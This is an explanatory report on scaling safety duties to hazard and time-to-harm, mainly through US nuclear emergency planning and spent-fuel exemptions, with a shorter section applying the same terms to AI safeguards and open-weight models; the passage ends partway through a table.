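# Scaling Safety Requirements to Hazard and Time-to-Harm, from Nuclear Power to AI

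## What does it mean to scale safeguards to hazard and time-to-harm?

Safety regulators usually set stricter requirements for more dangerous operations, which they call a graded approach. For example, an oil refinery might be required to run its own fire brigade, but a hardware store that sells paint thinner would not. Regulators sometimes also require less of an operator if an accident at its site would unfold slowly, because people would have time to act. US nuclear regulators have reasoned this way since the 1980s, and companies and governments now have to decide whether rules for artificial intelligence should work similarly.

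Nuclear power is a stark example. Each operating US reactor has an emergency planning zone, generally about 10 miles in radius, where officials plan evacuations and other prompt protective actions in advance. Under the current federal rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, the plant's operator must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications in the control room, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes after that. The authorities must then have the means to alert people throughout the zone within about 15 more minutes. Barnes (2024) explained for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, in *Alert and Notification*, that a siren alone is not enough because people must also get a message that informs or instructs them. These duties may soon change. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*,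 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, proposed a licensing overhaul in July 2026 that includes emergency preparedness, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, aimed to have a final version before the commissioners around the turn of the year.

After a reactor shuts down permanently, its spent fuel cools in a pool of water, and the owner can eventually ask the NRC for an exemption from many of these requirements. In 2020 the commission granted one for Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) reported that one commissioner, Jeff Baran, voted against it. In NRC's *Historical Perspective and U.S. Nuclear Regulation Commission Staff Evaluation Considerations*, agency staff give two main reasons for such exemptions: the one accident that could still seriously affect people nearby is very unlikely,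 and it would leave "considerably more time" to respond. The first reason is about likelihood and the second is about speed, so they need separate terms.

### The basic terms

A burst pipe will do for examples. Suppose it bursts in an upstairs apartment while the tenant is out.

The *hazard* of a water pipe is the harm it could do if it burst, regardless of how likely that is. The hazard is much greater above an archive of old manuscripts than above a closet full of mops. *Risk* combines the hazard with its likelihood, so new plumbing lowers the risk to the manuscripts but doesn't change the hazard. A *safeguard* is any measure required to prevent harm, to detect and announce it, or to limit it once it has begun. Examples are sound pipes, a leak alarm, and a shutoff valve that the tenant can reach. An insurer who requires all three above the archive, but only the valve above the mops, takes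 a *graded approach*.

Safety rules can be based on hazard or on risk. In 2026 the NRC proposed a separate licensing route for microreactors, which National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* summarizes. To qualify, a reactor may hold at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. This limits the hazard regardless of how likely an accident is. The applicant must also show that an accident would give a person at the site boundary a radiation dose of no more than 1 rem. The applicant can analyze either a "maximum hypothetical accident", which is a deliberately pessimistic worst case, or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively conservative. The second option partly accounts for risk, because someone has to judge what is credible.

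The other terms concern time. *Time-to-harm* is the interval from the event that starts an accident or attack to serious harm. For the burst pipe, it might be the three hours before water comes through the archive ceiling. *Detection delay* is the part of that interval that passes before anyone able to act knows of the event, in this case the two hours until the tenant comes home. *Response time* is how long an effective response then takes, here 20 minutes to find the valve and close it. The *time margin* is the time-to-harm minus both of these, which leaves 40 minutes. If the tenant had gone away for the weekend, the same leak would have had a negative margin.

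Nuclear engineers use a related quantity, the grace period. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines it as the time for which a safety function holds without staff having to act, typically between 20 minutes and 12 hours. Automatic equipment can provide a grace period, and so can physical properties such as a containment structure's capacity to absorb heat. Staff may need longer than the grace period to act effectively, so a long grace period does not by itself prove that the time margin is positive.

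The same glossary defines the graded approach as making controls as strict as the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control warrant. The definition does not mention speed, though a regulator could perhaps consider it under the "particular characteristics of a facility", which the glossary also mentions. Still, anyone who relaxes a rule because an accident would be slow is adding to the standard definition and needs to justify the addition.

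Two more terms describe how regulators take time into account. An *alerting duty* is a legal duty to warn the public or notify authorities, often within a fixed period. A lease that requires the tenant to phone the building manager within ten minutes of finding a leak creates a private version. A *credited response* is a human or technical reaction that a regulator counts on when it relaxes another requirement. If the insurer waives the leak alarm because a caretaker lives in the basement and walks the halls every hour, the insurer has credited the caretaker, and protecting the manuscripts then depends on the caretaker making those rounds. NRC staff did something similar for Oyster Creek, a closed plant in New Jersey. NRC's *Evaluation of Exelon Generation Company, LLC's Request for Exemptions* accepted 10 hours as enough time for workers to get water back onto the spent fuel and, if a release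 still threatened, for outside agencies to protect the public.

### Five quantities that a rule can follow

"Danger" is too vague for a rule to scale with because it covers at least five quantities: how severe the harm is for each person affected, how likely it is, how many people are exposed, how fast it arrives, and whether anyone can reverse it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, already lists several of these quantities separately. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments for companies whose models can do many different kinds of task, and it lists traits that contribute to a large-scale risk. A risk may grow with the model's capabilities or reach. It may have "high velocity", meaning that it could materialize faster than anyone can counter it. It may be difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code also lists two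 traits that do not fit neatly into the five quantities: a risk may set off chain reactions, and a few people may be able to trigger disproportionate harm.

In many accidents the five quantities rise and fall together, but using one as a proxy for the rest can set the wrong priorities, as radiation injuries show. A dose above a certain threshold can redden the skin, and injuries of that type usually appear within months. Leukemia and solid cancers typically appear years later, and the IAEA notes that they generally have no threshold, so even a small dose carries a small chance of them. Ranking these harms by speed would put reddened skin ahead of leukemia, although leukemia is more severe.

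A useful measure of time-to-harm ends at the exposure or earlier. A cancer that takes ten years to appear does not give officials ten years to prevent it, because evacuation helps only people who have not yet received the whole dose. NRC staff use a much earlier endpoint when they review spent-fuel exemptions. The heat-up time that the NRC calculates ends when the fuel reaches 900°C, the temperature at which they expect its metal cladding to catch fire. At that point, nobody outside the plant has received any dose from the fire.

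The second case is the reporting deadlines in the Code of Practice. A company that learns its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure has two days to send the authorities a first report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a person's death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Severity would explain why death has a shorter deadline than injury, but not why the disruption has a shorter deadline than either, even if it has killed nobody. A failing power grid affects many people and gets worse by the hour, while a faster report cannot help someone who has already died, so reach and speed probably counted for more than severity in setting the deadlines.

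### Preventing, warning and responding

Safeguards also differ in purpose. Some aim to prevent an accident from starting, some require someone to detect it and give warning, and others require people to respond, either by stopping the accident partway or by getting the public out of its path. At an operating reactor, for example, the operator must estimate how long it would take to evacuate the surrounding zone, and must redo the estimate if population growth lengthens the slowest evacuation by 25 percent or 30 minutes, whichever is less. State and local authorities practice their response plans with the plant every two years.

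A long time-to-harm bears mainly on warning and response, because prevention acts before an accident begins. The pipe is just as likely to burst whether the archive has three hours or three minutes to respond, so a slow leak doesn't justify worse pipes. But sirens that reach everyone within 15 minutes add little if the neighbors have a day to leave, and an evacuation that officials organize on the spot might then work nearly as well as one they have rehearsed. The spent-fuel exemptions follow this pattern. The NRC staff drop the 10-mile zone and its formal offsite plans, and they allow more time for notifying outside authorities. They still require the onsite emergency plan, the notification itself, and the trained staff who would refill the pool. Those trained staff matter more after the exemption, because they are part of the response the NRC is relying on.

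Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or detection depends on the event from which we measure time. Inspecting the plumbing is prevention if we measure from the moment a pipe bursts, but detection if we measure from when corrosion began years earlier. In the second case, the slowness of corrosion is a good reason to inspect once a year rather than every morning. An argument that an accident would be slow is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting event.

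When harm develops slowly, there is more time to warn people once somebody notices it, but it may also go unnoticed for longer, as a slow leak behind a wall can escape notice for longer than a burst pipe. Alerting rules treat this delay in detection differently. A reactor operator's first 15 minutes, allowed for declaring an emergency, begin when the indications become available in the control room, so they include any time that passes before someone notices them. Operators may not treat those minutes as a grace period for fixing the plant before they declare an emergency. Under the Code of Practice, the clock starts only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that took a month to trace a blackout to its model could still meet the two-day deadline. The Code also commits companies to look for incidents, in police and media reports among other places, but sets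 no deadline for doing so.

### AI models, agents and open weights

The AI terms come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. An *AI model* is a computer program that takes in inputs and performs tasks such as predicting, classifying or writing text. Most models today learned to do this from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. What a model has learned is stored largely in its *weights*, numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training. An *AI system* is a model plus other software. In a chatbot, that software can include a chat window and filters for harmful content.

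An *AI agent* is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight. It can use tools, create files, take actions on the web and hand work to other agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that this autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. An agent can shorten the time-to-harm while people respond no faster.

AI safeguards fall under the same three kinds of duty. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests (prevention), monitor use (detection), and can cut off an account or withdraw a model (response). They combine these layers because no single one works reliably. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers given 10 attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. When prevention fails this often, safety depends a good deal on detecting misuse and responding to it.

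Developers can monitor and withdraw a model, however, only while they control it. If a developer keeps the weights private, people use the model through the developer's service, where it can watch and intervene. *Open weights* are weights that anyone can download. Once they are released, the developer cannot recall them, other people can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model can be used where nobody monitors it. The developer can still do a lot to prevent harm before release, but afterwards most of the detecting and responding falls to others. In late 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. An open model may therefore be less capable than a closed one but harder to withdraw, and a rule based on capability alone would give it the lighter duties.

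## Why might slower harm justify fewer duties?

Since slowness makes an accident neither rarer nor less destructive, it can justify lighter duties only if people with more time are more likely to stop the harm. The argument fits on one line:

expected harm = chance of the starting event × chance that the response fails in the time left × consequences

Expected harm is an average over many years or many sites. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, counting deaths and injuries in money. If the response fails half the time, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. The time left to respond is the time-to-harm minus the detection delay.

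Sirens, call lists and rehearsed evacuations help only if they make the response more likely to succeed. The yearly value of a warning plan is therefore the yearly chance of the accident, times the consequences, times how much the plan reduces the chance that the response fails. If people would have enough time to respond successfully without a plan almost every time, that reduction is close to zero, and the operator can reasonably question whether to keep paying for one.

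### What a plan is worth: an illustrative example

Suppose that officials take a median of 2 hours to respond if they improvise and half an hour if they have a plan. Suppose also that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.8. About two-thirds of responses then take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median, and one in 20 takes more than 3.7 times the median.

The response fails if it takes longer than the time left. If the time left is *t* and the median response time is *m*, the chance of failure is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.8), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For example, with 9.5 hours left and a median of 2 hours, ln(4.75) / 0.8 is about 1.95, so the chance of failure is about 2.6%.

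Three accidents could have the same likelihood and damage as above but differ in speed and in when someone notices them. The fast one does serious harm 75 minutes after it starts, and someone notices it after 30 minutes. The two slow ones each take 10 hours to do serious harm. Someone notices the first of these after 30 minutes, but nobody notices the second for eight hours.

| Accident | Time left | Failure if improvised | Failure if planned | Value of the plan per year |
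|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.75 hours | 89% | 31% | about $580,000 |
| Slow, noticed early | 9.5 hours | 2.6% | 0.01% | about $26,000 |
| Slow, noticed late | 2 hours | 50% | 4% | about $460,000 |

If the plan costs $200,000 a year, it is well worth the money for the fast accident but not for the slow one that someone notices early. If an equally slow accident goes unnoticed for eight hours, the plan is again worth more than twice its cost. A rule based only on time-to-harm would treat the two slow accidents alike.

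A slow accident can also justify the plan if it does enough damage. If the damage were $80 billion, the plan would just about pay for itself even with 9.5 hours left. But a plan does little when there is hardly any time. With six minutes left, even the planned response fails 98% of the time, and the plan is worth only about $22,000 a year. The operator would do more good by spending the money on automatic shutdown equipment or a safer design. Warning plans are most valuable when there is usually enough time for a rehearsed response but not for an improvised one.

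All of this depends on how slow the slowest responses are. In 2022 the NRC published IDHEAS-ECA, a method for estimating human error that calculates the chance of running out of time in much the same way. NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution because it best fitted recorded times from nuclear plants, where a few crews often took much longer than the rest. They suggest a spread of 0.28, which comes from actions inside control rooms, and warn that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere. At that spread, the improvised response to the slow accident noticed early would fail less than once in 50 million times, but at a spread of 1.2 it would fail about one time in 10. A handful of drills can't show which spread is closer to the truth, because very slow responses are rare.

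The example also treats the time left as known exactly. The NRC staff caution that using a single figure makes failure look less likely than it is, because some accidents will move faster than estimated.

### How much credit do nuclear analysts give for extra time?

Engineers estimate the middle term of the formula using human reliability analysis, the study of how often people fail at a task in given conditions. NRC analysts use several methods, including SPAR-H. It starts with a 1 in 100 chance that an operator misjudges a situation ("diagnosis") and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip in carrying out a decision ("action"). The analyst then multiplies these figures by factors for eight conditions, such as stress, training and available time.

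*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007), co-written by Blackman, who helped develop the method, traces the factors to their source. It matches each level of available time to an entry in an older handbook, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) of 1983, which lists how often control-room staff fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time. If every other condition is normal, the factors are as follows.

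| Available time | Matching time in THERP | Multiplier | Chance of a failed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | none | certain |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

For a reactor at low power or shut down, the analyst may choose any multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 for expansive time.

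Having an hour instead of 20 minutes thus makes failure 100 times less likely, while having a day instead of an hour makes it only another 10 times less likely. This fits the argument that extra time helps a lot at first and less later.

The evidence is weaker than the powers of ten suggest. The first version of SPAR-H, in 1995, gave no extra credit for having more than 30 minutes in low-stress conditions. In 1999 the developers added levels that reward favorable conditions. Boring and Blackman write that such levels generally rest on expert judgment, with no direct link to THERP or to data. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that they also match extra and expansive time to THERP entries. Even if the match is sound, the figures are for trained crews reading instruments in a control room, whose task is very different from that of county officials organizing an evacuation.

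Analysts can also easily give too much credit for extra time. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, compare the time available with the time the task requires. They class time as expansive when the margin is longer than the task itself. The tenant with the burst pipe, who comes home with an hour left for a 20-minute job, would qualify because the margin is 40 minutes. Boring and Blackman match the same level to a full day.

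The problem is worse in severe accidents, which often last a long time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of IDHEAS-ECA Method in Human Reliability Analysis during Severe Accident*, compared the two methods on one emergency task, getting water into the cooling circuit of an HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. They found that applying SPAR-H directly could make human error look much less likely in a severe accident than in a milder one. The long time window outweighs everything else in the calculation. The result is implausible because a severe accident requires several teams to coordinate in a situation they have practiced little in simulators.

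IDHEAS-ECA avoids some of this by separating the probability of running out of time, Pt, from the probability of making a mistake despite having enough time, Pc. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). More time reduces Pt, but not necessarily Pc. The earlier example included only Pt, so it left out a plan's effect on mistakes. Suppose that improvising officials send people the wrong way 5% of the time, and rehearsed officials do so 1% of the time. The plan then reduces these mistakes by four percentage points however long the accident takes, which is more than the 2.6 points it gained from speed in the slow accident noticed early.

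The NRC makes a similar point in the December 2025 edition of its handbook for risk analysts. It tells them not to put the chance that a single human action fails below 1 in 100,000 without special justification, however much time there is. With enough time people may eventually do the right thing, but they may also make an early mistake they can't undo. The handbook's example is Three Mile Island, where "many hours were available, but mistakes were still made".

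### Perrow's "tight coupling"

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory of accidents from Three Mile Island, and it includes an earlier account of why speed matters. His *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) defines a system as *tightly coupled* if people must complete its processes within a certain period once they have begun. Unlike many other health care organizations, hospitals are tightly coupled.

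In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists other features of tight coupling. The steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method works, and the only spare people or supplies are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order, or find a substitute, as when a university replaces an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a broken part, and that part's failure brings down others.

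Coupling therefore depends on how many ways people have to respond, as well as how much time they have. If only one pump can refill a pool and that pump is broken, a crew with 10 hours may be no better off than a crew with one. The extra time is much more useful if a fire engine could also refill the pool. A regulator who relaxes a duty because an accident would be slow should ask what people could do in that time and how many ways they would have to do it.

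Perrow's theory has a second dimension, *interactive complexity*, which means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, four failures that the operators could have handled separately occurred together. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. People need longer to understand what is happening in a system this complex, and tight coupling leaves them less time to do so. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the ones that could cause the worst catastrophes.

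Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which does make systems more complex. They point out that designers can also loosen the coupling, and argue that air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes before they become dangerous.

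If Dulac and colleagues are right, time to react can be a safeguard that somebody has to maintain. A regulator who drops a warning duty because aircraft are far apart needs to make sure they stay far apart. Dulac and colleagues also note that aircraft carriers can delay or divert landings, particularly in peacetime. A time margin measured in calm conditions may be much smaller in an emergency.

Perrow offers two dam disasters as evidence that warning saves lives. By his count, 3,000 people died at the Vaiont dam in Italy, where they had no warning, while only a few died at the Teton dam in the United States after a few hours of warning. The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to warning, because the floods also struck different valleys with different numbers of people in their path.

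### Five conditions for relying on slowness

The formula and the accidents above suggest that a long time-to-harm makes a response reliable only if five conditions hold. Someone must detect the event early, the response must work, someone must be able to carry it out, the starting event must not also disable the response, and it must not be too late to stop the harm when people act. These conditions apply to the NRC's 10-hour criterion for spent fuel, which the next section examines, and later sections apply them to AI.

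The NRC already requires something similar on a smaller scale. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA may assume that a crew would correct its own error only if the crew can go back and do the task properly, there are signs that something is wrong, at least one person is responsible for watching for those signs, and there is enough time to correct the error after they appear.

**Early detection.** In the example, eight hours of delay undid most of the benefit of the accident taking 10 hours. Operators also have to understand what they detect. At Three Mile Island, they could see that something was wrong but misread what it was. More time sometimes helps. Perrow credits a newcomer, who arrived about two hours into the accident, with the insight that kept the whole core from melting. According to the NRC handbook, new people and new cues can break a mistaken mindset, and 10 extra minutes may make no difference,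 whereas a change of shift can make a large one.

**A response that works.** Response time should be counted until people are safe. NRC staff tell analysts to count the time until the plant reaches the desired state, which can be much longer than the time needed to open a valve. For an evacuation, this means counting until the last people are out, rather than until the sirens sound. A record without disasters doesn't prove that a response works. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government calculated, according to Perrow, that American plants had had 17 releases with similar potential in 20 years. None caused a similar disaster, because other conditions were missing. If a town escapes harm by luck, such as the wind blowing the gas away from it, that is little evidence that an evacuation would have succeeded.

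Extra time helps only if someone is able to carry out the response. Under the NRC handbook, analysts check whether tools, spare parts, lighting, radio contact and people with the right skills would be available, keeping in mind that staffing varies by time of day and day of the week. Relaxing a rule can itself reduce that ability. An estimate that officials could improvise a response in 2 hours may be based on officials who have drilled together for decades. If the drills stop and the median response time rises to 5 hours, the chance of failure with 9.5 hours left rises from 2.6% to about 21%.

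**Extra time helps only if the starting event leaves people able to respond.** An earthquake that drains a fuel pool could also block the roads and cut the power to the pumps. If there is a 10% chance that the starting event disables the response for good, the chance of failure can't fall below 10%, whether people have 9.5 hours or 95. For this reason, analysts using the handbook check whether the equipment would still be available after the starting event and any other failures, and whether heat, flooding, radiation or extreme weather would keep people from reaching it. Backup equipment stored elsewhere might help, but a conventional warning plan may not, because the same earthquake could knock out the sirens.

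Slower harm might justify fewer duties if people have time to stop it. But an accident can become unstoppable long before it hurts anyone. Once a dam has begun to give way, it may be impossible to save, even if the flood takes hours to reach the nearest town. People can use those hours to evacuate, but not to repair the dam. The relevant time-to-harm therefore depends on which response the regulator is counting on. If that response is repair, the regulator should measure only up to the last moment when repair is possible.

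### Slow harm that is visible and slow harm that is hidden

Some harm develops slowly after a visible start. If a fuel pool drains, instruments can show the falling water level at once, and workers can spend the following hours adding water. Other harm goes unnoticed for much longer. Workers who breathe in asbestos fibers usually notice nothing at the time, and mesothelioma, a cancer the fibers cause in the lining of the lungs, typically appears decades later.

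A long time-to-harm provides no time margin if people learn about the danger only when the harm appears. If a worker falls ill 30 years after first breathing the fibers, and that illness is how people learn about the danger, the detection delay is also 30 years. The time margin is then zero, even before counting the time needed to respond.

A hidden delay can increase the total harm, because exposure continues while nobody knows about the danger. A factory that exposed 100 new workers a year to a dangerous dust would expose about four before the first case appeared if the illness took two weeks to develop, but 3,000 if it took 30 years. A regulator who set duties by time-to-harm alone would apply lighter rules to the slower-acting dust.

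The remedy is to monitor for something that appears before the illness. An employer who samples the air can find asbestos fibers long before anyone is sick and stop the work before most of the exposure occurs. For a hazard like this, slowness is a reason to require more monitoring, because without it nobody would know that exposure had begun.

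## Why may shut-down reactors stop preparing to warn the public?

A leaking pool of spent nuclear fuel causes harm slowly and visibly. Because it would take hours before the fuel could catch fire, the NRC has excused permanently closed reactors from most of their duties to warn the public.

The duties date from 1980, when the NRC made emergency plans for the surrounding area a condition of running a reactor. A year earlier, officials had to work out evacuation plans during the accident at Three Mile Island. Planners assumed that a severe accident could release radiation as little as half an hour after it began. Even today's limits, which allow 45 minutes across three 15-minute steps, would be too slow in that case.

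### Which duties end

A typical exemption changes the duties as follows.

| Duty | Operating reactor | After the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | Within 15 minutes of the first indications | Promptly, with no 15-minute limit |
| Notify state and local authorities | Within 15 minutes of declaring | Usually within 60 minutes of declaring |
| Alert people nearby | Sirens or an equivalent, within about 15 minutes | No duty |
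| Plan evacuation and sheltering | Formal offsite plans for a zone of about 10 miles | No zone and no formal offsite plans |
| Plan to protect food and water | A zone of about 50 miles | No zone |
| Keep an onsite emergency plan | Yes | Yes, in reduced form |

The extra 45 minutes for notifying officials would take less than a tenth of a 10-hour warning. Losing the sirens and evacuation plans matters more, because county officials would have to warn and evacuate people using whatever general plans they have for floods or chemical spills.

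### The accident that remains

NextEra shut down its Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa on August 10, 2020, and asked for exemptions starting 10 months after the shutdown. In NRC's *Evaluation of Request by NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC for Exemptions*, agency staff considered accidents that could still happen, such as a worker dropping a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods). By 19 days after shutdown, the public's radiation dose from this accident would no longer be high enough to call for evacuation or sheltering, because most of the dose comes from radioactive iodine, which decays quickly.

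The pool might also drain without a fire. Water shields people from the fuel, so without it some radiation would scatter off the air above the building and reach the site boundary. Someone standing there would take about 198 days to receive 1 rem, the dose at which federal guidance begins to recommend protective action.

A fire is much more dangerous. Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. Spent fuel keeps giving off heat as its radioactive atoms decay, and the water in the pool carries that heat away. If the water is lost, the fuel heats up. At about 900°C the zirconium reacts with oxygen fast enough to heat itself further, and the fire could spread from one fuel assembly to the next. In a draft of their main study of such fires, NRC staff judged that the consequences offsite would be comparable to those of a severe accident at an operating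 reactor. Shutting down a reactor makes the worst accident slower and less likely, but the hazard stays large while the fuel is fairly recently out of the reactor.

### The 10-hour sum

To get the exemption, an owner must show that the hottest fuel would take at least 10 hours to reach 900°C after losing all cooling. The basic calculation is short:

heat-up time = heat capacity × temperature rise ÷ decay heat

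Warming the fuel and its cladding by one degree takes roughly 0.45 kilojoules per kilogram of uranium. Heating them from a pool temperature of 30°C to 900°C therefore takes about 390 kilojoules per kilogram. If the fuel gives off 10 watts per kilogram, it produces that much heat in about 11 hours.

| Decay heat per kilogram of uranium | Time to reach 900°C |
|---|---|
| 100 watts | 1.1 hours |
| 20 watts | 5.4 hours |
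| 10 watts | 10.9 hours |
| 4 watts | 27 hours |

Fuel gives off 100 watts per kilogram only in the first weeks after shutdown, so the owner can gain time by waiting. NextEra's more detailed analysis found that after 10 months of decay, Duane Arnold's hottest assembly would take at least 10 hours to heat up. NRC staff got similar results from their own calculations. With the round figures above, 10 hours corresponds to about 11 watts per kilogram.

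The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that all the water vanishes at once and that the fuel then loses no heat to the air or anything else around it. A real leak would take time to uncover the fuel, and some heat would escape.

### What has to happen within 10 hours

Ten hours is a time-to-harm, so the margin also depends on how quickly workers notice the leak and respond. They should notice it quickly. Duane Arnold, for example, had two water-level instruments with a readout and alarm in the control room, continuous temperature monitoring, and four radiation monitors on the floor around the pool.

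Portable pumps are the main response to a loss of water from the pool. The NRC's draft final rule on closing reactors, *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning*, describes industry guidance that the agency accepted after the September 11 attacks. The pumps must run without plant power and be able to add at least 500 gallons a minute to the pool, or spray 200 gallons a minute onto the fuel. If the hottest assemblies sit together rather than among cooler ones, workers should be able to deploy the pumps within two hours. A crew that noticed the loss of water immediately and met this target would have about eight hours to spare.

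The pumps can supply more than enough water to remove the fuel's heat. Boiling away 500 gallons of water a minute removes about 70 megawatts, while 100 tonnes of uranium at 11 watts per kilogram gives off only 1.1 megawatts. The hard part would be keeping water on the fuel if the pool had a large hole. NRC staff expect workers to add or spray water, using equipment and procedures prepared in advance, rather than repair the hole within 10 hours.

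Radiation could hinder the emergency response. The calculation starts the 10 hours when the pool is already empty, and NRC staff acknowledge that the dose rate directly above the bare fuel would be high. They rely on radiation-protection staff to keep people out of that area, but this would also keep workers from carrying a hose to the edge of the pool. Workers would have to set up the spray before the water was gone or operate it from a distance. It may therefore be too late for some responses long before the fuel reaches 900°C.

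The NRC also counts the same 10 hours as time for the workers to cool the fuel and time for outside agencies to respond. That works only if the agencies start preparing while the workers are still trying to cool the fuel. In the earlier example, improvising officials took a median of 2 hours and failed 2.6% of the time when they had 9.5 hours. If they first waited 5.5 hours to see whether the workers succeeded, they would have 4 hours left and fail about 19% of the time.

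Finally, people must still be able to respond after the event that drains the pool. Large earthquakes and dropped fuel casks account for most of the risk at a closed reactor. A dropped cask would leave the roads and phone lines intact, and Duane Arnold's crane could hold its load through any single failure. An earthquake strong enough to break a thick concrete pool could also block the roads, making it harder to respond.

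To address this, the NRC requires owners to have procedures for communicating with outside organizations after an earthquake, and a plan for getting pumps and emergency power from elsewhere. Owners must also show that an earthquake has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of breaking the pool, or that air alone would keep the drained fuel cool enough. If the fuel stays in the pool for three years after the exemption, the yearly limit keeps the total chance below 3 in 100,000. So for earthquakes, the case for the exemption depends more on the accident being rare than on the 10 hours.

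### From impossible fires to slow ones

The NRC first excused closed plants for a different reason. In the early 1990s, its staff asked whether air flowing through a drained pool would keep the fuel from igniting. If it would, they reasoned, plants would not need to prepare to warn the public of a fire.

In *Status of Regulatory Exemptions for Decommissioning Plants* (2002), William Travers, the agency's executive director for operations, explained to the commissioners how this reasoning had failed. He wrote that staff had known in 1993 that debris could block the air channels and allow a fire, but had dismissed such accidents as close to "strictly hypothetical". Over time, some people took this to mean that a fire was impossible once the fuel had cooled long enough.

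The NRC's 2001 technical study contradicted them. In the draft, NRC staff had put the period of vulnerability at about five years after shutdown, but in the final version they concluded that they could not name any period after which a fire was impossible. An earthquake or attack violent enough to drain the pool could also crush or shift the assemblies, and nobody could predict how air would then move between them. Even without such damage, a partly drained pool can be a problem because the remaining water obstructs airflow.

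The 10-hour test avoids this difficulty by assuming no air cooling, so blocked channels don't affect the result. Two plants had already received exemptions on this basis in the 1990s: Big Rock Point in Michigan, with a heat-up time of 14 hours, and Maine Yankee, with 10. But passing this test means much less than passing the old one, in which owners argued that air would cool the fuel and a fire wouldn't happen. An owner who uses the 10-hour test admits that a fire could happen and asks the NRC to count on people to prevent it or evacuate.

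NRC staff defended that exchange in the draft study. They described emergency preparedness as the main second line of defense for fuel pools at operating reactors, which lack many of the backup systems that protect the reactor itself. But they saw no need for formal plans for rapid action at a closed plant, because people would have considerable time to act. They thought such a plant would still need mainly a way to recognize the accident and notify state and local officials. They estimated that after a year of decay, a fire would start 10 to 12 hours after the fuel was uncovered.

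The final study found that the risk was low even assuming every drained pool would burn. It did not include sabotage, so after the September 11 attacks the staff reviewed the exemptions they had already granted. Travers advised against withdrawing them. Air would cool the fuel at every closed plant if the fuel's channels stayed open, and if they didn't, the fuel would still take at least 25 hours to ignite. Travers also expected very few early deaths, citing an estimate of one early death near a typical plant even if nobody left until after the release. He warned that a fire could cause many later cancers and large property losses, but thought early evacuation would do little to reduce them.

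**This reassurance does not apply to the later exemptions.** The plants Travers reviewed had fuel at least five years old, while Duane Arnold's exemption applied after 10 months. His low estimate of early deaths depended on the decay of ruthenium, the element most responsible for such deaths in a fuel fire. Its longest-lived important isotope has a half-life of about a year, so roughly 3% remains after five years, compared with 57% after 10 months. The draft study, which considered newer fuel, found that a timely evacuation could prevent many early deaths. When the fuel is newer, people therefore have less time to evacuate, and evacuation can prevent more early deaths.

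### Exemptions become a rule

Between 1998 and 2013 no US power reactor closed permanently, and the NRC put off writing general rules. Then four reactors closed in 2013 with little notice: Kewaunee in Wisconsin, Crystal River in Florida, and two at San Onofre in California. Kewaunee's owner received an exemption in 2014. Vermont Yankee, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had also received exemptions by the end of 2020. The wait varied with the heat in the fuel. It was about 15 months at Vermont Yankee and 16 at Three Mile Island, compared with 10 at Duane Arnold.

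Some people objected to this. NRC staff recount that the closures at San Onofre and Vermont Yankee in particular led to requests for hearings. In 2014 Senators Edward Markey, Barbara Boxer and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to bar such exemptions until an owner had moved all its fuel into dry casks. Air cools these heavy sealed containers without pumps, so the fuel no longer depends on a pool. Congress did not pass the bill. Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against the Three Mile Island exemption, but the commission approved it.

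In December 2014, the commissioners asked for a general rule so that owners would not need a separate exemption each time. The version published in the Federal Register (2022) divides the closing of a reactor into four levels.

| Level | Starts when | Emergency planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All fuel is out of the reactor | Onsite and offsite plans continue, with some reductions |
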